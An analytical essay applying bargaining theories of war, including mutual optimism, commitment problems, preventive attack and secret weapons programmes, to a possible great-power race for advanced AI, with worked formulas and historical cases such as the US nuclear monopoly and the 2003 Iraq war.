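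Suppose two states each hold half of a territory, but one of them would win a war for all of it nine times out of ten. If its losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the territory's value, it expects war to leave it with the equivalent of eight-tenths. It has only half, so it demands more. The weaker state might give way, but the stronger one does not know exactly how much its rival would concede before fighting. If the stronger state already held nine-tenths of the territory, it would have nothing to gain from war. A very unequal pair can therefore be peaceful or dangerous depending on how they have divided the territory, and a state whose AI had recently made it much stronger might hold a share that no longer matched its power.

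Powell assumes that both sides know the odds of winning and are uncertain only about each other's willingness to fight. His model therefore doesn't cover misjudged strength, but it helps explain the effects of misjudgement. The two equals in the table each hold half of the territory and face a war cost of 0.1. Neither would gain by attacking, but each thinks it has a 67 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 0.57 from a war and considers its half too small. At ten to one, if the weaker state holds the 9 per cent of the territory that matches its strength, its mistaken estimate leads it to expect only about 7 per cent from a war, so it keeps what it has. If the hegemon had taken everything, the same estimate would lead the weaker state to expect a gain from fighting. A hegemon therefore has a wider margin for error if it leaves others a fair share of what they want.

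Historical studies have not settled whether equal strength between states makes war more likely. Powell lists earlier studies that found equality more peaceful, others that found preponderance more peaceful, and others that found no relation. One study found equality more peaceful in the nineteenth century and less peaceful in the twentieth. Another found the least war when states were either equal or very unequal in strength. Under Powell's theory, these results may conflict because most of the studies compared states' strength without measuring whether each state was content with what it had.

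Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* disputes the link between equality and conflict more directly. New states usually appear in groups, as when an empire breaks up, and neighbours that become independent together tend to stay similar in strength for a long time. They are also likely to have unsettled borders and other quarrels dating from their foundation. Gibler found that controlling for any one of several measures of the conditions in which states entered the international system removed the statistical relationship between equality and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. Gibler also found no relationship between equality and war. Neighbours of equal strength may fight because they are new neighbours, in which case we can infer little from Reed's finding about long-established powers such as the United States and China.

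Uncertainty might even make governments more careful. Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states are prudent when they cannot tell how a war would end. They also consider the relative strength of two states a poor measure of that uncertainty, partly because other countries might join the war. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), they found that moving from low to high uncertainty, with all else equal, reduced the probability of conflict from 15.6 per cent to 9.7 per cent. In a different test, it reduced the expected number of conflicts a year much more, from about 11 to less than 1, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

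Bas and Schub's result does not contradict the condition for war, because being unsure of the outcome is different from disagreeing about it. If two governments both put their chances at 50 per cent, they are about as uncertain as possible about who would win, but their estimates add up to 100 per cent, so their excess optimism is zero. The equals in the table are in danger because each has drawn a confident and mistaken conclusion from poor evidence. *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty promotes peace when the information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often claim more precision than they have. Schub expects this most often when governments exclude their diplomats from the estimate and when the leader has no combat experience. A government that admitted it could not tell which country had the better AI might be safer than one with a precise but wrong answer.

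Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, argues that the likelihood of conflict between roughly equal states depends especially on how uncertain they are about the losses it would bring. Two countries with equally strong AI programmes could know fairly well how much damage a war would do, or have very little idea.

### Learning from a rival's willingness to fight

Mutual optimism also faces a theoretical objection. A government that expects to win ought to wonder why its rival is prepared to fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then decides whether to compare numbers. If both agree, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins.

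A player who ignored the other's reasoning would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob will not play with less than a 4. If she has a 4, she can at best tie, so she should refuse. Bob reasons in the same way, so neither will play with less than a 5. A player with a 5 can now only tie or lose, and should refuse too. A player with a 6 then knows that any willing opponent also has a 6. They would tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

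Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for states with private information about their strength. If a supposedly weak rival stands firm, a rational government should conclude that it has underrated the rival or overrated itself. The proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can call for a settlement at any time before war starts. The result also holds under some departures from perfect rationality, such as when leaders take certain reports at face value.

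In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can insist on a settlement, because it would let a state impose peace on an opponent that preferred war. They reason that in a longer negotiation, where a state content with its share could always prolong the talks, that state would never concede anything, because its opponent could not attack without its consent. Real governments can attack without permission, which is why others sometimes make concessions to them.

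In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. The first state does not know whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either kind of opponent but would waste a concession on a weak one. A low offer would satisfy only a weak opponent and would mean war with a strong one. The first state makes the generous offer only if its estimate of the probability that the opponent is strong exceeds a threshold:

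threshold = (s − w) / (s − w + a + b)

Here s is a strong opponent's chance of winning and w is a weak opponent's, and a and b are again the costs of war. Suppose a government does not know whether its rival is half as strong as itself or twice as strong. With the lottery formula, the rival's chance of winning is either one-third or two-thirds. If war would cost each side 0.1, the threshold is 0.625, so a government that thought the two possibilities equally likely would make the low offer. It would knowingly accept a 50 per cent chance of war because the expected gain was worth the risk.

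The gamble is less attractive when there is less uncertainty about the rival's strength. If the rival's chance of winning were either 45 or 55 per cent, the threshold would fall to one-third, and the same government would make the generous offer. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) reaches a similar result for a government that divides resources with an opposing group of unknown military power. The government guarantees peace when uncertainty is low and risks war when it is high. A hegemon has less reason to gamble. If it did not know whether a rival was a fiftieth or a two-hundredth as strong as itself, the rival's chance of winning would be less than 2 per cent either way. A war that cost the rival 0.1 would not be worth fighting, so the rival would accept whatever the hegemon offered.

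War in Slantchev and Tarar's model requires both sides to be optimistic. The government must think its opponent is probably weak, and the opponent must know it is strong. Fey and Ramsay object that the government stops being optimistic when the opponent refuses its offer, since only a strong opponent would refuse. The government would then like to offer more, but it cannot do so in the model. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this problem disappears if there are more than two possible levels of strength. A refusal might then show only that the opponent is not at the weakest level, so the government could still hope that it faces a moderately strong opponent and make another offer that a very strong one would refuse.

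Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, revisited the argument using models in which either side can start a war on its own. In these models, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Fearon had already made part of this point against Blainey, arguing that two governments may agree completely about their strength and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

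Misjudged strength can still do harm. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, another article by Fey and Ramsay, looks for results that hold for every possible bargaining procedure. When states are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, some procedures can avoid war entirely. When they are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that leaves them free to reject a deal carries some risk of war. The two pairs of scholars disagree about whether "mutual optimism" is the right explanation, but in both pairs' models, private information about strength can lead to war.

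How much a government learns from its rival's confidence depends on why it thinks the rival is confident. Alice knows that Bob has looked at his die and understands the game, so she can learn from his confidence. But a government with a powerful unreleased AI model might assume that its rival stood firm only because the rival had never seen the model. As Slantchev and Tarar observe, someone who believes the opponent cannot recognise the truth will not change their mind whatever the opponent does. If both governments had secret models, each could dismiss the other's confidence as ignorance and so ignore a warning that ought to stop them.

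Even a good measure of each side's optimism would not show which crises will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) points out that if uncertainty always led to war, states would foresee the war and settle first. They can remain uncertain only if similar disagreements sometimes end peacefully. Researchers may be able to identify which pairs of states could fight, but their predictions of which crises will become wars may be little better than chance. Decades of peace between two well-matched AI powers would therefore be weak evidence that they had judged each other correctly.

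## Sudden jumps in capability and preventive attack

Two governments can agree about who would win a war today and still fight one if they expect the balance of power to shift. Suppose a leader and a challenger both know that new AI systems will make the challenger much stronger next year. Both would prefer some division of the disputed stakes to war. But next year the challenger will be able to demand a larger share, and no court can hold it to the earlier agreement. This is a commitment problem, because the challenger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The leader may therefore launch a preventive attack while it still has the advantage.

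Fearon points out that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but plainly nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth making. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, since Germany hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

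### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's model runs over many periods, which we can think of as years. The prize in dispute is worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it forever. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by C. It puts weight δ (delta) on the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

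If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

p₁/(1 − δ) − C

If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can offer is the whole prize this year. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with only what a war would be worth at the new odds. Peace is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) − C]

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

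p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)²C

With δ at 0.9 and a negligible cost of war, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning attacks if it expects its chance to drop below 88.9 per cent, a fall of about 1 percentage point. A state with a 50 per cent chance attacks only if it expects a fall of more than about 6 percentage points, and a state with a 10 per cent chance never attacks, however large a fall it expects.

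Concessions are less likely to keep the strong state from going to war. Owning the whole prize for a year is a big improvement for a state that could expect only half of it from a war. A state that could expect nine-tenths gains very little from the same offer, so even a small loss in later years outweighs that gain.

Mistaken forecasts are a serious problem for hegemony. A wide lead may keep errors about the present balance from causing a war, but make a government more likely to attack because of errors about the future. A state with ten times its rival's strength can badly misjudge the present balance without a war. But it attacks if it wrongly forecasts a 2-point fall in its chances next year, whereas a state facing an equal rival would not.

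Measuring in percentage points exaggerates the difference, though. Under the lottery formula, a state's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, so a leader with a 90 per cent chance is nine times as strong as its challenger. To provoke the leader to attack, the challenger would have to grow by 12.5 per cent, which would lower the leader's chance to 88.9 per cent. Between equals, the rival would have to grow by 25 per cent. If forecasting errors are proportional to the rival's strength, the leader is therefore about twice as easy to provoke as a state facing an equal, rather than five times as easy.

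### What the cost of war changes

The losses from war hardly matter in Fearon's condition. If fighting lost the leader the equivalent of a full year of the prize, the fall needed to provoke war would rise only from 1.1 points to 2.2. Heavier losses discourage the declining state from attacking now, but the rising state can exploit that same reluctance next year by demanding more, so keeping the peace only postpones most of the loss.

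Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats cost differently. War destroys a fraction d of the prize permanently, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and both states care almost as much about the future as the present, it is sure to attack when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The fall in a state's odds of winning that would lead it to attack doesn't depend on its starting odds, so it is the same for a leader as for a state equal to its rival. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no fall is large enough to lead to an attack, because the fall, Δ, cannot exceed 1.

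For less patient states, the starting odds still matter a little. With δ at 0.9, Powell's assumptions give these thresholds:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall that provokes a leader with a 90% chance | Growth in the challenger's strength that this takes | Fall that provokes a state with a 50% chance | Growth in the equal rival's strength that this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 points | 1.13 times | 5.6 points | 1.25 times |
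| 5% | 7.0 points | 1.8 times | 11.4 points | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 13.5 points | 2.8 times | 17.9 points | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 28.9 points | 5.7 times | 33.3 points | 5.0 times |
| 40% | 75.2 points | 52 times | No fall is enough | No growth is enough |
| 50% | No fall is enough | No growth is enough | No fall is enough | No growth is enough |

If no decline is coming, these figures show how far a state's forecast can be wrong before the error leads it to attack. The leader's margin grows from about 1 point to almost 29 as the share of the prize destroyed by war rises from zero to 20 per cent. When war destroys 5, 10 or 20 per cent, it takes a forecast of greater rival growth to provoke the leader than to provoke a state equal to its rival. At 40 per cent, no forecast would provoke the equal state, but an extreme one could still provoke the leader because it has more to lose.

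A dominant state is therefore most dangerous when it thinks it would lose almost nothing in a war, as it might if its rival could not retaliate. It would be much less dangerous if its rival had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack.

The model makes other assumptions that matter for AI. It treats war as final, so the winner never has to worry about its rival again. But a raid on a data centre might delay a project by only a few months, and the attacker would then face the same decline with an angrier opponent. The model also assumes that both states know the size and date of the shift, and that neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake.

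### Fast and slow shifts

The same decline is less dangerous when it happens gradually. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. If that chance will fall by 20 points next year, the leader attacks. If it will fall by 20 points spread evenly over four years, the leader prefers peace, because the challenger can let it keep the whole prize during those four years, which is worth more than keeping it for one. A capability jump is dangerous because it leaves too little time for such a concession.

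A rising state could also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon finds precedents in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains. But sharing power can create its own commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused a Soviet demand for some small islands, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Powell calculates that a concession of this kind is sure to cause a war only if it shifts the odds by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the threshold is 11 percentage points. A very large shipment of AI chips might shift the odds that much, though a few islands rarely would.

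Powell shows that an advantage to striking first works in the same way. A government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power in the rival's favour. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and attacking first rather than being attacked would raise each side's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points, no peaceful division can satisfy both. Cyberweapons that shut down an opponent's defences might create an advantage that large. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet the military case for doing so did not worry them until late in the crisis.

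A jump in capability that nobody foresees cannot provoke a preventive attack, because the rival that is falling behind does not know it has a reason to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, argues that China would probably notice and respond if the United States took months or years to reach superintelligence. A large algorithmic breakthrough might catch China unawares, though IAPS would find such a jump surprising after years of fairly steady progress. The danger would then be coercion rather than war, because the rival may have no good options left by the time it finds out.

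### Uncertain forecasts

Governments have to guess how the balance of power will change, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* builds this into a model of war. States in the model estimate coming shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where everyone knows what is coming. A sudden favourable change in the balance is also less of a threat to peace than earlier theories suggest. Tests on past power shifts and wars between states found support for the model.

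The worked example shows how doubt can restrain a government. The leader would attack to avert a certain fall of 20 points, because that exceeds its threshold of 13.5. If it thinks the fall has an even chance of happening, it expects to lose 10 points on average, so it waits. It would need to be about two-thirds sure of the fall before it attacked.

Doubt restrains the leader less when the feared loss is enormous. If the leader feared that a rival's superintelligence would cut its chance of winning from 90 per cent to zero, it would attack even if it thought this only 15 per cent likely. A government that believes a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage fears a loss close to that. The calculation assumes that the leader must decide now. If it can wait and learn more without losing its chance to act, it has a further reason to hold off.

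Better information can also lead to a war that would otherwise have been delayed by uncertainty. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made growing concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. Similarly, a leading state that got an accurate forecast of its rival's AI might learn that it had worried too little.

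In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slow and uncertain path to AGI is safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states could misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

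Kreps's argument and *Peaceful Uncertainty* are mostly about different kinds of doubt, so they conflict less than they seem to. When two governments have poor information about present strength, both can expect to win, while poor information about the future makes a preventive attack harder to justify. A long ambiguous period would create much of both kinds of doubt, and it is hard to say which would have the larger effect.

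### What leaders believe about AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. Their study comes from the research organisation RAND. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

- the characteristics of the shift in power that leaders expect
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be
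- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or excessive demands from it, is inevitable

Fearon's condition includes the first and third. It assumes the second, because war in the model is always decisive, and the fourth follows from the commitment problem. Real governments may be more optimistic about their rivals than the model assumes. A state that expected a stronger neighbour to treat it much as before would have less reason to attack, however large the shift in power. Pledges of restraint are meant to create this expectation, but Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an aggressive state could make the same pledge and break it once it had the power.

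Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The greater risk of war to preserve a monopoly fits the worked example when the costs of war are low, where the state in the strongest position attacks over the smallest decline. Winning the race might therefore not end the danger, because the winner could attack to preserve its monopoly.

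According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep those advantages. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. The two views may not be far apart, since even a low probability of war between nuclear powers is a significant risk.

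In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards AGI, but thinks the true rate of progress matters less to stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Fearon's condition supports this, because p₂ is always a forecast. A government that wrongly expected a rival to become invulnerable to nuclear attack would have the same motive to strike as one that was right.

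Mueller nevertheless doubts that AI will make war much harder to deter. Leaders must both want to attack and decide that attacking is a good idea, and they are usually unwilling to take large risks knowingly. China might not want to stop an American project if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. Smaller attacks worry Mueller more. A cyberattack or an assassination may look easy to deny and unlikely to do the attacker much harm, which would put the attacker near the top of the table even when a full-scale war would be ruinous. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in a war. Unfortunately, AI companies have strong incentives to oversell it, because large promises attract investment.

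Exercises give some evidence that beliefs have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI crisis. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game about the AI race in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack less likely. However, players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, so they may be too willing to start one.

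Mathematical games can also point towards conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of increasingly complicated games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

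The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting a player who is cheated in one round punish the cheat in the next. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests why this might fail here. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A successful shot prevents the victim from punishing the shooter, and a weapon that eliminated a rival's power to respond would have the same effect.

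Root's last version adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI, systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers can make cooperation worthwhile. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each country. Game theory cannot show whether this is true without good estimates of what each country would gain by racing and what both would lose if the race went wrong, and these are among the things governments are most likely to misjudge.

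### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was a declining leader of this kind between 1945 and 1949. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought it might take the Soviets as long as 20 years, while some of the leading scientists expected it to take fewer than five. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, but the CIA repeated the same dates in an estimate on 20 September.

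Some people argued for acting before the American atomic monopoly ended. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The debate continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, but the Truman administration disowned the speech.

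A preventive war would have brought heavy losses and might not have worked. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied the plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Although the United States was the stronger power, its chance of winning with few losses was therefore far below 90 per cent. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 also rejected a preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

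The mistaken forecast may have helped keep the peace. A declining state has a reason to delay a preventive attack until just before power shifts, because it benefits from each year it keeps its advantage. A government that expected the Soviet bomb in 1953 would have thought it had several years to decide, but the monopoly was gone by the time it learned otherwise.

But the error cannot be the main explanation. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful, so the Americans had an enormous lead that they could expect to lose. They responded by building more weapons. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead that January, and the United States greatly expanded its arsenal over the following years. It could respond this way because a Soviet bomb did not stop it from making more of its own. A government that expected the first state with superintelligence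 to stay ahead forever would not think it had the same choice.

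## Hidden progress and attacks on suspicion

Fearon and Powell take the coming shift in power as given in their models of preventive war. This assumption fits a shift that happens because one country's economy is growing faster than its rival's. But a government chooses whether to build a weapon, and it may build one in secret. Its rival must then either attack a programme that may not exist or wait and perhaps find out too late. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this choice as a game in *Known Unknowns*.

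### The game

A leader and a weaker challenger divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds.

1. The challenger decides whether to start a secret weapons programme at a cost of k. The weapons will be ready in the second round.
2. If the challenger is arming, the leader finds proof with probability s. If the leader finds nothing, it cannot tell whether there is anything to find.
3. The leader either offers the challenger a share of the prize or attacks. An attack stops any programme but costs the two sides a combined c.
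4. If the leader makes an offer, the challenger accepts it or fights.
5. In the second round they bargain again. A challenger that has armed can demand more, which makes the weapons worth g to it.

If the programme costs more than the challenger would gain from it (k is greater than g), the challenger does not arm. If war costs more than the weapons would shift in the challenger's favour (c is greater than g), the leader lets the challenger arm, because an attack would be worse for the leader than the weapons. Both cases are peaceful, but when g is greater than both costs, peace depends on what the leader can see.

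Suppose the leader sees everything. It would attack any programme at once, so the challenger would waste its money by starting one. It doesn't start, and the leader has no reason to attack. The threat can work even if the leader's intelligence is imperfect. The challenger gains g only if it escapes detection, so it arms only if:

(1 − s)g > k

When this condition holds, neither state can afford to be predictable. If the challenger never armed, the leader would never attack without proof, and the challenger could then safely arm and present the leader with a finished weapon. If the challenger always armed, the leader would always attack, and arming would be pointless. Each therefore has to act unpredictably:

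chance that the challenger arms = 1 / (s + (1 − s)g/c)

chance that the leader attacks without proof = 1 − k / ((1 − s)g)

The table gives the results when the weapons would be worth 0.3 to the challenger, and the programme and a war would each cause a loss of 0.1.

| Chance that the leader detects a programme | Chance that the challenger arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a challenger that was not arming |
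|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 17% |
| 67% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

Better intelligence makes war less likely, and a smaller share of the wars that do occur are mistaken. At first it also makes arming more common, because a leader that would probably have detected a programme is more reassured when it detects nothing. The last increase in the chance of detection, from 60 to 67 per cent, has the largest effect and eliminates the risk of war, whereas the increase from zero to 25 per cent barely reduces it.

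### Why dominance makes suspicion dangerous

A dominant state can usually attack without losing much, which lowers c. A weak state may also gain a great deal from one new weapon, which raises g. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, from a published exchange, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that American preponderance after the Cold War had both effects. The United States could attack most non-nuclear opponents without fighting another great power, and an opponent that acquired nuclear weapons would escape that threat.

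Keeping the chance of detection at 50 per cent and the cost of the programme at 0.1, their formulas give:

| | Chance that the challenger arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a challenger that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| War costs half as much | 29% | 43% | 56% |
| The weapons are worth twice as much | 29% | 71% | 67% |
| Both | 15% | 69% | 81% |

When war does less damage, the challenger is more cautious, so the total risk of war falls slightly. But the leader needs less suspicion to justify an attack, and more of its attacks hit a state that has done nothing. In the bottom row, the challenger arms only 15 per cent of the time and the leader goes to war 69 per cent of the time. A wide lead that protects against mistakes about present strength can therefore leave very little room for mistakes about hidden programmes.

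The leader's choice also depends on how long an attack stops the challenger from arming. In a longer version of the game, the two states play indefinitely, and an attack prevents arming for a fixed number of years. Suppose the leader has an even chance of detecting a programme, arming would give the challenger an extra ninth of the prize every year, a programme costs 0.1 and a war costs 0.2. Both states value next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's. If an attack prevented arming for only one year, it would not be worth making, so the leader would let the challenger arm. If it prevented arming for two to four years, the leader could instead keep the peace by paying the challenger not to arm.

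If an attack gained the leader five years, the leader would no longer be willing to make large enough concessions, and war would become likely. About 86 per cent of such wars would be against a challenger that was not arming, rising to 92 per cent if an attack gained ten years. An attack with longer-lasting effects is worth making on weaker suspicion, and it makes concessions less attractive by comparison.

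### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein's government was developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It found no such weapons and no active programme to build them. Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty and low expected costs were enough to explain the war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the administration doubt that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and had made even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb seem intolerable. Iraq readmitted United Nations inspectors in late 2002, but they could not prove that it had nothing to hide.

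The same theory explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which had a real nuclear programme. North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, so war would have been far more destructive than war with Iraq, where the evidence of a weapons programme was weaker. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few good military options there.

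The political scientist David Lake disagrees about the error, arguing in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that both governments deluded themselves. The Bush administration regarded Saddam as uniquely evil, while Saddam failed to send a clear signal because he was addressing several audiences at once. Replying to Debs and Monteiro, Lake questioned whether there was any uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. Officials acted on this firm but false belief and ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion.

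Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out, and that this doubt was enough to lead to war. They accept that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had disarmed. But they argue that the war's wide support in Washington, and the continuing debate over whether Al Gore would also have invaded, suggest that one president's biases were not the whole cause. They think misperceptions belong in a history of the war but were not necessary for it to happen.

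Debs and Monteiro's theory explains well why Iraq was a more tempting target than North Korea, but it explains the American evidence less well. The game has no false alarms, whereas American officials presented aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets as equipment for enriching uranium. Lake's point about cost is also a problem for the theory. If the leader in the first table thought a war would cost 0.1 when it would really cost more than 0.3, it would fight wars that it would have avoided had it known the true cost. The theory can include a leader that misjudges c, but it cannot explain the mistake. Dominance might be part of the reason, since a government that expects an easy victory has less incentive to examine what would happen afterwards.

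Other scholars doubt that the weapons caused the war at all. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the literature into a "security school", which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a "hegemony school", which thinks the United States wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. The administration's public case rested mainly on the weapons, but that doesn't establish that they were its motive. Butt (2019), also a sceptic, finds the theory of preventive war especially hard to reconcile with how the administration treated uncertainty. If the hegemony school is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion, and Iraq is poor evidence of how hegemony copes with honest mistakes, though it would still be a warning about what a hegemon may do with an ambiguous threat.

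### Why states stay opaque

Saddam could have tried much harder to show that Iraq had disarmed. According to Lake, he held back partly because doubt about Iraq's weapons might deter Iran and discourage a revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Inspectors could also learn where Iraq kept its conventional weapons, which would help anyone planning an attack.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) adds that Iraq had little to gain from honesty. International sanctions would probably stay in place whether it admitted to more of its past weapons work or went on denying everything. Saddam's government also had trouble controlling its own officials, so Iraq might not have cooperated even if its leaders had decided to. The United States could easily mistake this disorder for a plan to hide weapons.

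States may choose to hide their strength even without Iraq's history. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets. Each decides how much to arm, and then they bargain, with war as the alternative. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

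If a state always built exactly 100 missiles, its rival would come to base its offers on that number. The state could then secretly build only 60, save money and still get the same offers. Its rival would eventually stop trusting the number, and both would be back to guessing. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of capabilities. If they are right, governments will not reveal their AI capabilities merely because secrecy is dangerous for everyone.

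### Racing against the German atomic bomb

A government that suspects a secret programme may speed up its own work instead of attacking. The United States did this in the Second World War. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later built the American bomb feared that Germany was ahead.

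In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued as a fairly small research effort. The United States achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction that December, which Germany never did, and spent about $2 billion on its project.

The fear of a German bomb also led to attacks. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs damaged a plant at Vemork that made heavy water, a material useful in some reactors. American aircraft bombed the plant that November. Three months later, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians.

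In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, because the threat that had persuaded him to join no longer existed. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used two bombs against Japan the following August.

The mistake did not start the war, which was already under way, and the original fear was reasonable. But correcting the mistake did not end the project, which by 1944 had its own factories and leaders and another possible target. A state that starts a crash AI programme because of a false report may likewise keep the programme after it learns the truth, and its rivals would then have a real programme to fear.

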